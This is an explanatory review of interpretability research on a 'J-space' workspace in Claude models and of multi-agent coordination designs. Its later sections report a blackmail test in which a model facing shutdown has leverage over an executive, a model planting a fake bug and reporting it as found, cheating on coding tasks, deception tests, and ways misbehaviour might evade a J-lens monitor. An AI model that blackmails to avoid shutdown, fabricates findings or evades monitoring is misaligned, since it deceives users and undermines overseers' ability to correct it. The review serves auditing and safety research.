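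The weakest claim is that the model has a privileged set of representations, which it can report and use flexibly. The next is that these representations form a privileged stream, unified by something such as shared mechanisms that control what enters the stream and what effect it has. The strongest is that the stream is a full global workspace, which also connects specialised modules and sends the same information to all of them.

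Suppose the travel system sent dates to every part through one channel and prices through another, and neither channel affected the other. Dates and prices would then be a privileged set. If they instead competed for one line that every part could read, and what was on the line influenced what came next, they would form a stream.

Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long find the evidence for a privileged set strong. They also see signs of a stream, including the limited capacity, the effect of one reasoning step on the next, and the broadcast heads, but find none of them convincing. The true workspace, if there is one, may hold concepts that have no single token, and counting J-lens vectors would miss these. The results for the broadcast heads are averages, so each head might carry only a fragment of the J-space.

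They also point out that the way researchers found the J-space could explain some of its apparent unity. The J-lens selects directions that strongly affect the model's later output, so we should expect them to have wide effects inside the network, and those effects could occur by many unrelated routes. The paper's main comparisons use random directions, the outputs of single neurons and similar controls, which were not selected for their influence on later text. A better control would be a set of directions that affect the output just as strongly but don't correspond to words.

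*Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness* objects more harshly, attacking the focus on what a model can put into words and calling the J-space an unfalsifiable way to track consciousness. That complaint may be right about consciousness, but the claims about what the J-space does are falsifiable. The spider swap could have left the answer at 8, and more than half of the ordinary-strength swaps in the broadcast test did fail.

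### What the brain's workspace has that Claude's lacks

Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the neuronal version of the theory, call the paper a landmark but list several differences from the brain. The first concerns what they call ignition. When a faint image becomes just strong enough for a person to notice, brain activity either jumps to a strong, widespread state or dies away, rather than increasing gradually. In their first draft, they objected that nobody had shown such a jump in the J-space.

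Gurnee and colleagues also tested ambiguous words. They filled the gap in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" with a mixture of the input vectors for two countries and varied the proportions. In the early layers, the model's representation changed smoothly with the mixture. From about layer 38, where the J-space begins to show meaningful content, the representation stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them at a threshold.

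The researchers could measure this result without the J-lens, so the boundary at layer 38 probably isn't just a product of their method. The result is weaker evidence of a competition to enter a workspace, because the whole residual stream settled on one country, with the J-space settling somewhat faster, and the competitors were two readings of one word rather than messages from different modules. Dehaene and Naccache still say that ignition "remains to be fully demonstrated".

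They also note that 25 active concepts would far exceed the three or four items that people can usually hold in working memory, although the word-list results reduce the gap. Asking the model to hold a concept in mind while it did arithmetic only moderately worsened its performance.

The J-space has no neurons of its own, unlike the brain's workspace as Dehaene and Naccache describe it. They consider this difference unimportant for the question of what machines can do, but they take the absence of self-sustaining activity more seriously. In the brain, loops of neurons can keep a thought active, while a transformer passes information through its layers once for each token and then stops. The transformer can extend its reasoning by writing words and reading them back. At Dehaene and Naccache's suggestion, researchers at Anthropic studied sequences in which the first word determines the last,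 so that a sequence starting with "violin" ends with "river". In preliminary results, removing the J-space made the model worse at predicting the last word when other words separated it from the first, but not when the two were adjacent.

### Attempts to repeat the results

The third commentary is by Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind. He is persuaded that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory and that the J-lens gives partial access to it. He has no strong view on whether this resembles a global workspace, which he finds the least interesting of the paper's claims. Nanda and two junior researchers, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, also repeated several experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from another developer.

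| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Swapping the concept that the model is about to name | Weak effect in the expected direction |
| Asking the model to hold a concept in mind | Moderate success |
| Comparing J-lens vectors across layers | Similar blocks of layers, but less distinct |
| Swapping concepts in multilingual prompts | Success |
| Two-step factual questions | Some effect, but swapping the answer always worked better |
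| Poetry and arithmetic | Failure |

Nanda reports that the core claims replicated, which seems fair for the claim that readable intermediate concepts exist. But the replication is weakest on multi-step reasoning, where the original results are most interesting. He thinks the two-step questions may have been too easy. If the model represents both France and Paris partly by a general direction for French things, it can combine that direction with "capital city" in a single step, and swapping France then changes Paris directly. He suggests that experimental mistakes or a weaker model could explain the failures on poetry and arithmetic. He doesn't list the 192-trial broadcast test or the word lists among the experiments he repeated.

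His team also discovered that when a sentence was ambiguous, tokens meaning "what does this mean" appeared in Qwen's J-space. These are single tokens because Qwen's vocabulary includes some whole Chinese phrases. Given the line "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", the model normally recognised the pun. When the researchers pushed its vectors away from those tokens, one typical answer praised the nutritional value of eggs. Nanda calls the evidence preliminary, but if the finding holds up, the J-space may contain the model's next mental operation as well as the facts it is working with.

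*j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* reports a less successful attempt at replication on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. This result counts against assuming that every transformer has a workspace, but it doesn't contradict the results for Claude, since Gurnee and colleagues studied large models and leave open whether small ones have one.

### Modules with a workspace, or one network with a common format?

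For now, the evidence fits a single network with a common format better than a group of modules that share a workspace. Gurnee and colleagues say they have no evidence that the processing outside the J-space consists of encapsulated modules. Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long suggest that it may consist of many circuits, some simple and some sophisticated, with varying connections to one another. It isn't clear what sending information to "all the modules" would mean in such a network.

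The bottleneck is also much weaker than in the travel system. A text of 1,000 tokens has 1,000 residual streams, each with its own J-space contents, and attention can retrieve information from any earlier position. A language model can therefore lose the traveller's request from the J-space at one position and get it back from an earlier one, which the travel system can't do with its single line. Most of the information in each stream is outside the J-space but still reaches later layers.

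A common format explains the broadcast results without any of this machinery. With a common format, the network doesn't need a separate translation for every pair of circuits. For example, if the travel system's parts all write dates in the same form, the flight part can use a date from the calendar or from the host's email without a converter for each.

Nanda gives a similar explanation of why training would produce such a format. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it retrieves "basketball", "Chicago" and other facts before the text indicates which will be needed. Many later computations might use "basketball", whether the name was Jordan's or another player's, so it is efficient to represent the concept the same way every time. Any direction could serve as the shared representation, but a concept often leads the model to output the corresponding word. Training might therefore pull the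 shared direction towards the one that produces the word, which would explain why a lens built from output tokens can find it.

The format seems to come from learning to predict text, because Gurnee and colleagues also found the J-space in a base model, which hadn't yet been trained to act as an assistant. They don't know when it first appears or whether it appears suddenly.

The residual stream was already a shared medium before training, and training added a way of writing certain concepts to it that makes them far more useful to the rest of the network. This helps meet the integration requirement, because a concept in that form can affect many kinds of answer. It doesn't support the single-part claim, because the J-space is a set of directions that many circuits use, not a part that understands what those circuits are doing.

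A mixture of experts would be a better place to look for modules with a shared workspace, because its experts are separate by design. Nanda's team tried the J-lens on one, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, and it seemed to work reasonably well, though they did little checking. Other developers have published J-lenses for open mixtures of experts, including two more Qwen models in *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a Gemma model in *jspace lenses*, and a model with 256 routed experts per layer in *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)*. Calculating a lens doesn't show that the directions it finds work as a workspace. Nobody appears to have published the full set of swap, capacity and broadcast tests on a mixture of experts.

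The lens may also underestimate the importance of a concept that matters mainly because it brings in different experts. A Jacobian describes the effect of tiny changes, which rarely alter which experts the router chooses, and *DeepSeek-V4-Flash — early-lens & J-lens artifacts* includes a version that holds the router fixed. A more informative experiment would swap France for China and record which experts then run and what each contributes to the answers about capitals, languages and continents. If many experts with different jobs responded to the same swap, and removing the concept from the J-space stopped them all from responding, there would be much better reason to describe them as modules sharing a workspace.

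## Does a language model's workspace direct what it does?

Swapping France for China in the J-space changes what Claude says about a country's capital, language and continent. But besides answering questions, an agent acting for a purpose has to choose between options, prepare for later steps and hold back from the obvious response, and the J-space might play little part in any of these.

A language model's workspace might track what the model is doing without affecting it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research for general readers, compares this possibility to a scoreboard in a game. Researchers can rule it out by changing the J-space, but not just by reading it.

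### Planning, choosing and holding back

To write a good rhyming couplet, a model has to prepare the end of a line in advance. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Claude follows "The soldier marched into the night" with "Prepared to face the coming fight". The J-lens already showed "fight" at the start of the second line. When the researchers replaced it with "light", the line ended in "morning light". The word before the rhyme also changed, which suggests that the J-space does more than store the last word for later use. Otherwise, the line could have ended in "coming light". This is a single couplet, and the attempt to repeat the poetry experiments on Qwen failed, so planning may not work this way in every model.

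In another experiment, the model chose between two options, A and B. The researchers listed its earlier choices, which ended with A, told it that the latest outcome had made it either happy or sad, and asked it to consider whether to repeat its choice or switch. Although the prompt named both strategies, the J-lens mainly showed "repeat" after a happy outcome and "switch" after a sad one. The model answered A in the first case and B in the second. When the researchers swapped the two strategies in the J-space, both answers flipped.

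Because "switch" doesn't specify an answer by itself, some later part of the network had to combine it with the record of the last choice to produce B, much as the travel system's flight part would have to turn "rebook" into a particular flight. So the J-space influenced the action by supplying a strategy. But something else had already determined that a sad outcome called for switching, and the experiment doesn't identify what that was.

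To study how Claude holds back an implied answer, Gurnee and colleagues wrote sentences that imply a concept without naming it, such as one about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. They asked Claude to name either the implied country or a different one. They used 63 items that Claude normally handled well in both versions, and removed the implied concept from the J-space at one of two depths.

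Removing France from the late workspace layers made the model less likely to say "France" in either task, as one would expect if those layers prepare the next word. Removing it from the early workspace layers hardly affected naming, but made the model fail to avoid the word about five times as often. An equally strong change to another concept of the same kind had a much smaller effect.

The model apparently needs an early representation of France to avoid saying "France", but not to say it. Dehaene and Naccache compare this to how the prefrontal cortex helps people and other primates suppress automatic responses. This finding may also help explain what happened when the researchers told Claude not to think about a concept while it copied a sentence. The concept entered the J-space about as often as when the prompt only mentioned it. Telling Claude that the concept was irrelevant kept it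 out more effectively, perhaps because a prohibition requires the model to keep track of what is prohibited.

### What runs without the J-space

The J-space clearly affects what the model does in these tasks, but the model can do a lot without it. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude eight passages whose language was obvious but never stated. For a Spanish passage, they replaced Spanish with French in the J-space while the model read the accompanying instruction.

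| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Detect a French sentence inserted in the passage | Yes | Yes |

The J-lens showed "Spanish" about equally often in all these tasks, but the concept steered the model in only some of them. Finding a concept in the J-space therefore doesn't show that the model is using it.

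This swap didn't change the J-space within the passage, so the model might have used the contents there to continue the text. An experiment on line lengths avoided this problem by changing the J-space at every position. To continue a text with lines of a fixed width, a language model has to track how many characters it has used on the current line. No numbers appeared in the J-space while Claude did this, and swapping any count in the forties for one in the sixties didn't move the line break.

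The count entered the J-space when the researchers asked about it. Claude said a line had 46 characters before the swap and 65 after it. When they asked only for the first letter of the number, the swap changed the answer from F to S. The network evidently keeps the count elsewhere for routine use and can bring it into the J-space when a question requires it.

Gurnee and colleagues also removed J-space contents more generally. At each position, they removed the ten most active J-lens vectors but kept any for the words the model was most likely to output next. They did this over three ranges of layers and tested Sonnet 4.5 on fourteen tasks.

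| Effect of the removal | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Almost none, even over the widest range | Multiple-choice exam questions, finding the odd one out, finding answers in a passage, classifying sentiment, judging whether sentences are acceptable |
| Scores well below those of the smaller Haiku 4.5 with its J-space intact | Decoding a simple cipher, completing analogies, summarising, trivia questions, multi-step questions, translation, writing sonnets |
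| Much less damage when the model wrote out its working than when it answered directly | School maths problems, tested both ways |

The researchers conclude that the model can still parse and classify text, but loses much of its ability to form an abstract picture of the context and produce output that depends on it. This conclusion fits the results on multi-step questions, where accuracy dropped to near zero in a separate check. It fits the trivia results less well, since many trivia questions require only a single fact.

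The tasks also differ in how the model answers. In the first row, it chooses from a few options or finds the answer in the text, while in the second it has to produce its own answer. Some of the damage may therefore reflect difficulty finding words for an answer more than difficulty reasoning. The model could still write, however, since the same removal changed far fewer of its predictions on ordinary documents.

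Gurnee and colleagues think the maths result arises because written working stores in the text what the J-space would otherwise have to hold. Suppose the traveller buys three tickets at 85 euros each and has a voucher for 40 euros. To give the total directly, the model must work out 255 and hold it internally while it subtracts 40. If it writes "3 × 85 = 255" first, later positions can retrieve 255 from the text, and only the subtraction remains. The text then serves as another shared medium, like the travel system's itinerary. Writing also gives the model more passes through its layers, so the extra computation may account for part of the protection.

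### What happened in the blackmail test

The tasks so far had a goal in the prompt, such as finding a total or avoiding a word. Gurnee and colleagues also studied a situation where the model's own values should matter. In it, Sonnet 4.5 works as a company's email assistant and discovers that an executive is having an affair. It also learns that the same executive plans to shut it down that day, so it has both a motive and a means for blackmail.

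The J-lens showed "leverage" and "scandal" as the model read about the affair, "threat" and "survival" when it read about the shutdown, and "threatening" and "murder" just before it began its reply. But the J-lens had also shown "fake" and "fictional" early on, and the model did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs, 30 for each of six versions of the prompt.

The researchers then removed 28 J-lens vectors for words and word fragments that suggested a test, such as "scenario", "simulation" and "mock". The model explicitly recognised the test in its written reasoning in 3 per cent of runs, down from 71 per cent, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (about 7 per cent).

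Recognising the test was therefore only one cause of the model's good behaviour. The model attempted no blackmail in the other 167 runs, mostly because it considered blackmail wrong whatever its situation. If recognising the test had been the only cause, removing that recognition should have led to far more blackmail.

The experiment also doesn't show how recognising the test prevented blackmail. The model may have behaved well because it thought someone was watching, or it may have had no motive because an invented executive couldn't shut it down. Both explanations predict more blackmail once the model stops recognising the test, but only the first suggests that it would behave worse whenever it thought nobody was checking. Researchers could tell them apart by convincing the model that the shutdown was real and varying whether it believed people were monitoring its emails.

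The removed vectors may have other functions. The vectors for "fake" and "sham" could help a model doubt any suspicious message, not just detect a test. Removing 28 unrelated vectors would help show how much of the blackmail came from disrupting the model in general.

"Leverage" and "murder" were in the J-space even though the model never attempted blackmail under normal conditions. That isn't very surprising, because anyone who understood those emails would probably think of blackmail. The J-space seems to hold interpretations and possible actions as well as intentions, and something else helps determine which of them the model acts on.

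### Training what the model would say

If the concepts that a model reasons with are the ones it could put into words, then changing what it would say about a situation should change how it acts there. Gurnee and colleagues tested this prediction on Haiku 4.5 with a method they call counterfactual reflection training:

1. The researchers start the model on one of ten thousand tasks and stop it partway through. In one example, it has just hidden a software fault by disabling the code that a test was checking.
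2. They add a question that asks the model to reflect, for instance on whether it has overlooked any principles.
3. They show the model twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes the values Anthropic wants Claude to have. The model writes a reflection that applies the relevant principles to the task.
4. They take the principles away and train the model to write that reflection whenever the question follows that task. They don't train it on how to continue the task itself.

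The researchers then tested the model without asking it to reflect. To test fabrication, they had it write a progress report after an agent had failed to find a software bug and planted a fake one. To test deception, they gave it roles with hidden instructions to mislead, such as a legal assistant who exaggerates risks so that clients pay more. Another language model graded the answers from 0 (honest) to 1 (fully deceptive).

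Training had made words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" more common in the J-space while the model processed the test prompts. The researchers therefore tested both models again after removing the vectors for such words, 176 in the fabrication test and 63 in the deception test.

| Model | Fabrication score | Deception score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| After reflection training | 0.07 | 0.05 |
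| Original, with ethics words removed | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| After reflection training, with ethics words removed | 0.22 | 0.23 |

The fabrication result is strong evidence that J-space contents can steer behaviour that involves values. After training, the two models' scores differed by 0.18, and removing the ethics words reduced the difference to 0.03. The removal didn't affect the original model's score, so it seems to have undone what the training added.

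The deception result is much weaker. Removing the words made both models more deceptive, and the gap between them narrowed only from 0.33 to 0.25. About three quarters of the benefit remained, so most of it must depend on words outside the list or on changes that the J-lens can't detect.

Training a model to reflect on a task when asked also changes what it does when nobody asks. This is probably because the model draws on earlier positions through attention when it writes the reflection. Training can therefore make the reflection easier to write by changing which concepts the network stores while reading the task. Those concepts are then available for whatever the model does next, whether or not it is asked to reflect.

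### A workspace without a point of view

Reflection training added values to a J-space that already existed. Gurnee and colleagues also compared Claude with its base model, which had learned only to predict text. In one prompt, a user mentions taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and says the pain has gone. At that point, Claude's J-space contained "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". When the dose was a standard 1,000 mg, it contained "safe". The base model's J-space contained "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses.

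Small sets of prompts about bereavement and various dangers gave similar results. The base model often wrote replies similar to Claude's, but concepts such as sympathy or danger tended to enter its J-space only when it began the assistant's turn. While it read the user's words, its J-space mostly reflected the user's perspective. After further training, the J-space held the assistant's reactions to the user before the assistant replied.

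Dehaene and Naccache find this one of the paper's most striking results, because the base model appears to make information widely available without monitoring itself. A workspace can evidently exist before a model has a stable character with its own purposes.

The two models have the same design, so the design can't explain why only one of them reads a message about an overdose as an assistant would. Claude's network has a lasting tendency, stored in its weights, to bring certain concepts into the J-space in certain situations. This tendency is a better candidate for Claude's purpose than the contents of the J-space, which come and go. It has much the same effect as a part that kept putting the traveller's request back on the travel system's shared line, but nobody has shown that a single part of Claude's network is responsible for it.

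A shared workspace also doesn't guarantee that the model acts on one consistent set of preferences. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare and lower food costs. They then wrote the opening of its answer in favour of the option it didn't prefer. The word "BUT" appeared strongly in the J-space, much more strongly than in the base model or when the opening matched Claude's preference. Claude still argued for the option it didn't prefer in 88 per cent of cases.

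When the researchers made Claude begin with a factual mistake, or with a choice that clearly didn't fit the person described, it defended the mistake only 3 per cent of the time. Claude can therefore reverse course after a bad opening, but its apparent objection had little effect here, so a workspace can make a conflict available to the whole network without resolving it.

### What an auditor can learn

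The J-lens can help auditors find where to look for things a model might do that its answers don't reveal. During a safety audit, Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some software, so it decided to plant one and report it as a discovery. The J-lens showed "panic" as the model changed its plan and "fake" as it wrote the word "add", before it wrote anything about deception.

The J-lens is less good at showing what a word represents in the model. "Fake" also appeared when Opus 4.5 recognised that someone had fabricated its search results to manipulate it, and when Sonnet 4.5 suspected that the blackmail scenario was artificial. An auditor would have to read the surrounding text, and ideally change the J-space contents, to find out whether the word accompanied a plan to deceive, a defence against deception or a suspicion about a test.

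Gurnee and colleagues also examined a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. They found words such as "secretly", "trick" and "fraud" in its workspace at the start of its answers to 40 ordinary coding requests. These words were almost absent from a normal model's workspace, so they could warn auditors before any cheating takes place. But many of them appeared when the model had only read documents about cheating and had not yet been rewarded for it. They may therefore reflect what the model had read as well as what it was disposed to do.

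Warnings are also hard to use when an auditor is looking for something rare. The researchers used the J-lens to build a simple score for whether a model thinks it is being tested, and compared it with another method that flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions in Opus 4.6's transcripts. The score separated flagged from unflagged positions fairly well. A randomly chosen flagged position would score higher than a randomly chosen unflagged one about 85 per cent of the time.

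If the scores in both groups were normally distributed with equal spread, a threshold that caught 80 per cent of the flagged positions would also catch about 26 per cent of the rest. An auditor would get roughly 160 correct warnings and 24,000 false ones. Gurnee and colleagues present the score only as a proof of concept and suggest that a language model could filter out the spurious cases.

An empty J-lens reading proves even less. In one transcript, a user writes in English about drinking vodka late at night, and the model replies in Russian. The other method indicated that the model had represented the user as Russian from the start of the message. An automated auditor using the J-lens found no Russian words before "vodka" and concluded that no such representation existed. The other method could be wrong, but the J-lens can also miss a concept that has no single token, or one that the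 network uses outside the J-space.

Gurnee and colleagues warn that misbehaviour could bypass the J-space if a model practised it enough. In their line-length experiment, Claude controlled where its lines ended without any sign of the count in the J-space, so a well-practised habit of deceiving users might be just as hard to detect. The warning applies most to behaviour that is the same every time. Deception that had to be adapted to each new user would probably need the kind of flexible reasoning that uses the J-space, although nobody can yet reliably predict which tasks require it.

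The cheating model is a small piece of evidence on the other side, because deception-related words became more common in its J-space after it had practised cheating on coding tasks. However, that practice was tiny compared with the amount of text from which a language model learns where to end a line.

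## Do agents built from several parts need a coordinator?

The J-space belongs to a single language model, but developers also build systems out of several models. Each model runs as an agent, meaning it uses tools in a loop and chooses its next step based on the results. One agent could replace the travel system's flight part and another its budget part.

These agents would be much less narrow than the parts they replaced. The old flight part couldn't use an email about a video call, whereas a language model can read the email and work out that nobody needs a ticket. Any of the agents could follow the whole trip if it had the right information, but developers still have to decide whether one of them should do so and direct the rest.

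### A module that configures all the others

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed a highly centralised design in his 2022 paper "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence". Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes the design's six modules. One of them, the configurator, "performs executive control". It receives input from the other modules and sets up the perception module, the world model, the cost module and the actor for a given task.

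LeCun (2022) describes the other modules in slides for a talk on the design. Perception estimates the current state of the world, the world model predicts future states, and the cost module computes the "discomfort" of a state. The actor looks for the best sequence of actions, and a short-term memory stores past states with their costs. The system can either react to a situation directly or plan. When it plans, the actor proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the outcome, and the actor adjusts the sequence to lower the cost.

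Suppose that, after the host moves the meeting to Tuesday, the cost module scores each plan by adding up the euros still to be spent, plus 1,000 if the traveller misses the meeting. Keeping the Wednesday ticket costs nothing more but makes her miss the meeting, so that plan scores 1,000. A Monday flight for 255 euros gets her there and scores 255, so the actor buys it. If the host had switched to a video call instead, the configurator would have had to change the cost module so that staying at home no longer counted as missing the meeting. Otherwise the actor would still have bought the flight, even though she no longer needed to travel.

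The configurator is close to a central controller, since it receives information from every module and determines how they work. But the goal is in the cost module, and the knowledge of cause and effect is in the world model. VentureBeat reports that some costs, the counterparts of hunger and pain, are built in, so the configurator doesn't set the goals entirely by itself. The configurator also has the hardest job, recognising what a new situation calls for, and a proposal can't show how well any module would do it.

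### An orchestrator, a group of peers or a shared board

Most systems of language agents use simpler arrangements. In the most common centralised one, an orchestrator agent divides the task among worker agents and combines their results. The workers don't contact one another. For the Lisbon trip, the orchestrator would ask one worker for Monday flights and another for hotels, then put together an itinerary.

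In a group of peers, every agent has the traveller's request, and the agents exchange messages until they agree. Because each agent can message every other agent, the number of links grows much faster than the number of agents.

Agents can also communicate through a shared board, like the common itinerary. The flight agent posts a fare and the budget agent reads it, but neither needs information about the other. Unlike a global workspace, a board can keep everything that anyone posts. The agents then have to choose what to read, which gets harder as the board fills up.

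| Design | What holds the goal | What has information about the whole trip | What must happen if the meeting becomes a video call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configurator | The cost module, as the configurator sets it | The configurator and the world model between them | The configurator changes what counts as a cost |
| Orchestrator | The orchestrator, which gives each worker a piece of it | The orchestrator, in summary | The orchestrator cancels the workers' tasks |
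| Peers | Each agent's own copy of the request | Nobody at first, and every agent in part after some discussion | The agent that reads the email persuades the others |
| Shared board | The request on the board | The board, and any agent that reads enough of it | One agent posts the news, and the others read it before they buy anything |

Although the orchestrator directs the workers, it receives their conclusions and little of what they read. If the flight worker reports "Monday, 255 euros" but omits the 10-kilo baggage limit, the orchestrator can't detect that the traveller's 12-kilo case of samples is too heavy.

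Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, call this loss a "coordination tax". They point out that a single agent avoids it because all its reasoning has access to the same history. So an agent working alone is the nearest thing to one part that holds every consideration together. An orchestrator directs other agents but has a poorer view of the task than a lone agent does.

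### What happened when researchers compared the designs

Kim and colleagues ran the largest controlled comparison described here, with 260 combinations of design, model and test. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the strongest of which were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every design had the same tools and instructions and about the same total token budget, an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. The agents in a team therefore had to share the tokens that a single agent could use alone.

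They compared a single agent with three kinds of team: an orchestrator with workers, peers that debated until they agreed, and agents that had no contact and whose answers were joined together by a program. The table gives each team's success rate relative to the single agent's. On the finance test, for example, the orchestrated teams succeeded 63.1 per cent of the time and the single agent 34.9 per cent, a relative improvement of about 81 per cent.

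| Task | Single agent's success rate | Orchestrator | Peers | No contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +75% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | 0% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks with 16 tools | 62.9% | −1% | +6% | −11% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −3% | −5% | −15% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50% | −42% | −70% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can read company filings while another follows the news and a third studies operations, and their findings can be combined at the end. Crafting an object in Minecraft is harder to divide because its few steps depend on one another. A single agent built a stone wall in three steps, by looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and crafting the wall. An orchestrated team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to separate agents, although only the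 crafting needed doing, and used much of its budget on messages.

The Lisbon trip involves both independent and interdependent tasks. Flight and hotel searches can run separately, but once the host moves the meeting, the new date affects the flight, the flight affects the cost, and the cost may rule out the hotel. An orchestrator might therefore help with collecting options but get in the way when the plan has to be revised.

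The results offer little support for orchestrators over peers. Orchestrated teams did better by one or two percentage points on finance and software, while peers did better by three to five points on the other three tasks in the table. Kim and colleagues also tested a hybrid, an orchestrator whose workers could contact one another. It was the best team on software and Minecraft, but did worse than a single agent on both. Across all tasks and designs, using a team lowered performance by an average of 0.3 per cent.

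The most reliable pattern is that teams help less when a single agent is already good. Kim and colleagues estimate that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45 per cent of the time. Their results include exceptions on both sides of that threshold. A team of peers improved on a single agent that already succeeded at 63 per cent of office tasks. On command-line tasks, a single agent succeeded only 34 per cent of the time, yet adding an orchestrator made the result 19 per cent worse. Their statistical model explains less than half of the variation in performance, but it is better at ranking designs and correctly predicted the best one for 87 per cent of the combinations held back to test it.

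Kim and colleagues left out shared boards because, they argued, classical boards assume messages in a fixed format, while language agents write ordinary prose. That is a reason to expect language agents' boards to differ from those of the 1970s, but the agents can read prose on a board as easily as in a message. In the nearest comparison, Yu, Zhao and colleagues' workspace outperformed an orchestrator, though the orchestrator may have been a poor one.

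### How errors spread with and without a centre

If a flight agent misreads a date and nobody checks it, the hotel agent may book the wrong nights and the writing agent may send the host the wrong arrival time. Kim and colleagues analysed records of agents' work to measure how far such mistakes spread. They estimated that, compared with a single agent, errors were amplified 4.4 times with an orchestrator, 7.8 times among peers and 17.2 times among agents that had no contact with each other.

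These figures estimate the extra work that failures between agents caused, so they don't mean that isolated agents gave 17 times as many wrong answers. Isolated agents failed 63 per cent of their tasks on average and single agents 53 per cent, which is about 1.2 times as many failures. Peers failed 52 per cent and orchestrated teams 54 per cent, so orchestrated teams amplified errors less than peers did but didn't succeed more often. When Kim and colleagues accounted for the other features of each design, error amplification had no clear effect on performance by itself.

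The kinds of error are more informative. The baseline figures are ranges.

| Error | Baseline | No contact | Peers | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring a fact already established | 15.8–25.2% | 24.1% | 11.2% | 8.3% |
| Contradicting itself | 12.3–18.7% | 16.8% | 11.5% | 9.1% |
| Misunderstandings between agents | None | 0% | 3.2% | 1.8% |

Ignoring an established fact is a failure of integration. Connecting the agents to an orchestrator cut the rate of this failure from 24.1 to 8.3 per cent. Connecting them only to one another cut it to 11.2 per cent, about four fifths of the same improvement. Most of the benefit therefore came from contact between agents, and the orchestrator added a little more.

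Checking probably explains that extra benefit. The orchestrator compared the workers' reasoning before combining their answers, and peers challenged each other in debate. Nothing compared the isolated agents' answers, so they are a weak baseline for judging a central coordinator. A fairer test would give isolated agents a checker that can reject inconsistent answers but can't assign work. If that system did as well as the orchestrated one, the advantage would come from catching mistakes, not from central control.

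### How much of the gain comes from the coordinator

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports a much larger advantage for a centralised system. A lead agent plans the research, starts several subagents that search at the same time, and decides from their results whether to search further. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents, the system did 90.2 per cent better than Opus 4 alone on Anthropic's internal test. When asked to name all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, the lead agent divided the companies among its subagents, while the single agent searched slowly, one step after another, and failed.

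Unlike Kim and colleagues, Anthropic didn't hold the token budget fixed. A single agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many, so the multi-agent system had nearly four times the resources. On a public test of finding obscure information on the web, Anthropic found that the number of tokens alone explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance, and it concludes that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help to use enough tokens on the problem. Anthropic also didn't test a version in which the same subagents worked as peers, so the 90 per cent figure is good evidence for searching in parallel but weak evidence for having a leader.

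Anthropic acknowledges that its lead agent had to wait for a whole set of subagents to finish before it could continue. Meanwhile, it couldn't redirect them and they couldn't consult each other. If the host cancelled the meeting during the search, the subagents would keep comparing flights until they had finished. The lead also saved its plan to a separate memory, because the system would cut off its working text once that passed 200,000 tokens, so even with a lead agent, the system relied partly on a written record to keep track of its goal.

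Subagents also needed information about more of the goal than their own piece, so the lead's overview was of little use until it shared much of it with them. When early versions of the lead gave short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others both studied the supply chains of 2025. Anthropic fixed this by having the lead give each subagent an objective, an answer format, advice on sources and clear limits.

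Kim and colleagues found further evidence against the importance of a highly capable orchestrator when they mixed strong and weak models on the web test. In all three companies' model families, orchestrated teams did better with strong workers under a weak orchestrator than with weak workers under a strong one. With Anthropic's models, a weak orchestrator and strong workers scored 42 per cent, while a team of only strong models scored 32 per cent. Mixed teams didn't beat all-strong teams with OpenAI's or Google's models, and all of these results come from a single test. Still, if success depended mostly on one agent's understanding of the whole task, weakening that agent should have lowered scores more than weakening the workers.

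Coordination also gets expensive quickly. A single agent took about 7 turns per task, peers about 26 and orchestrated teams about 28. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to the number of turns, *T*, for a system of *n* agents:

*T* = 2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)^1.724

The curve gives about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. With a fixed budget, each turn must get shorter as the number of turns grows, and the researchers conclude that beyond three or four agents, each turn contains too little reasoning. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that teams building applications used the fewest tokens per agent when they had about eight agents. This number is higher partly because tokens per agent can fall even when the extra agents don't improve the result.

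### When a group is more than its members

A team can do well because each member works well alone, so success doesn't show that the team is acting as a unit. Riedl (2025) tried to measure the difference in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, using a game with no leader and no communication between players.

Each agent names a whole number, and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The agents don't know how many others are playing or what the others guessed. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

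Suppose ten agents each choose a whole number, aiming for a total of 63, and all follow the same strategy. If they all choose 7, the total is 70. They are told this is too high, so they all drop to 6, and the total of 60 is too low. They can go back and forth forever, because ten equal whole numbers always add up to a multiple of ten. To reach 63, they have to respond differently to the same message so that, for example, three settle on 7 and seven on 6.

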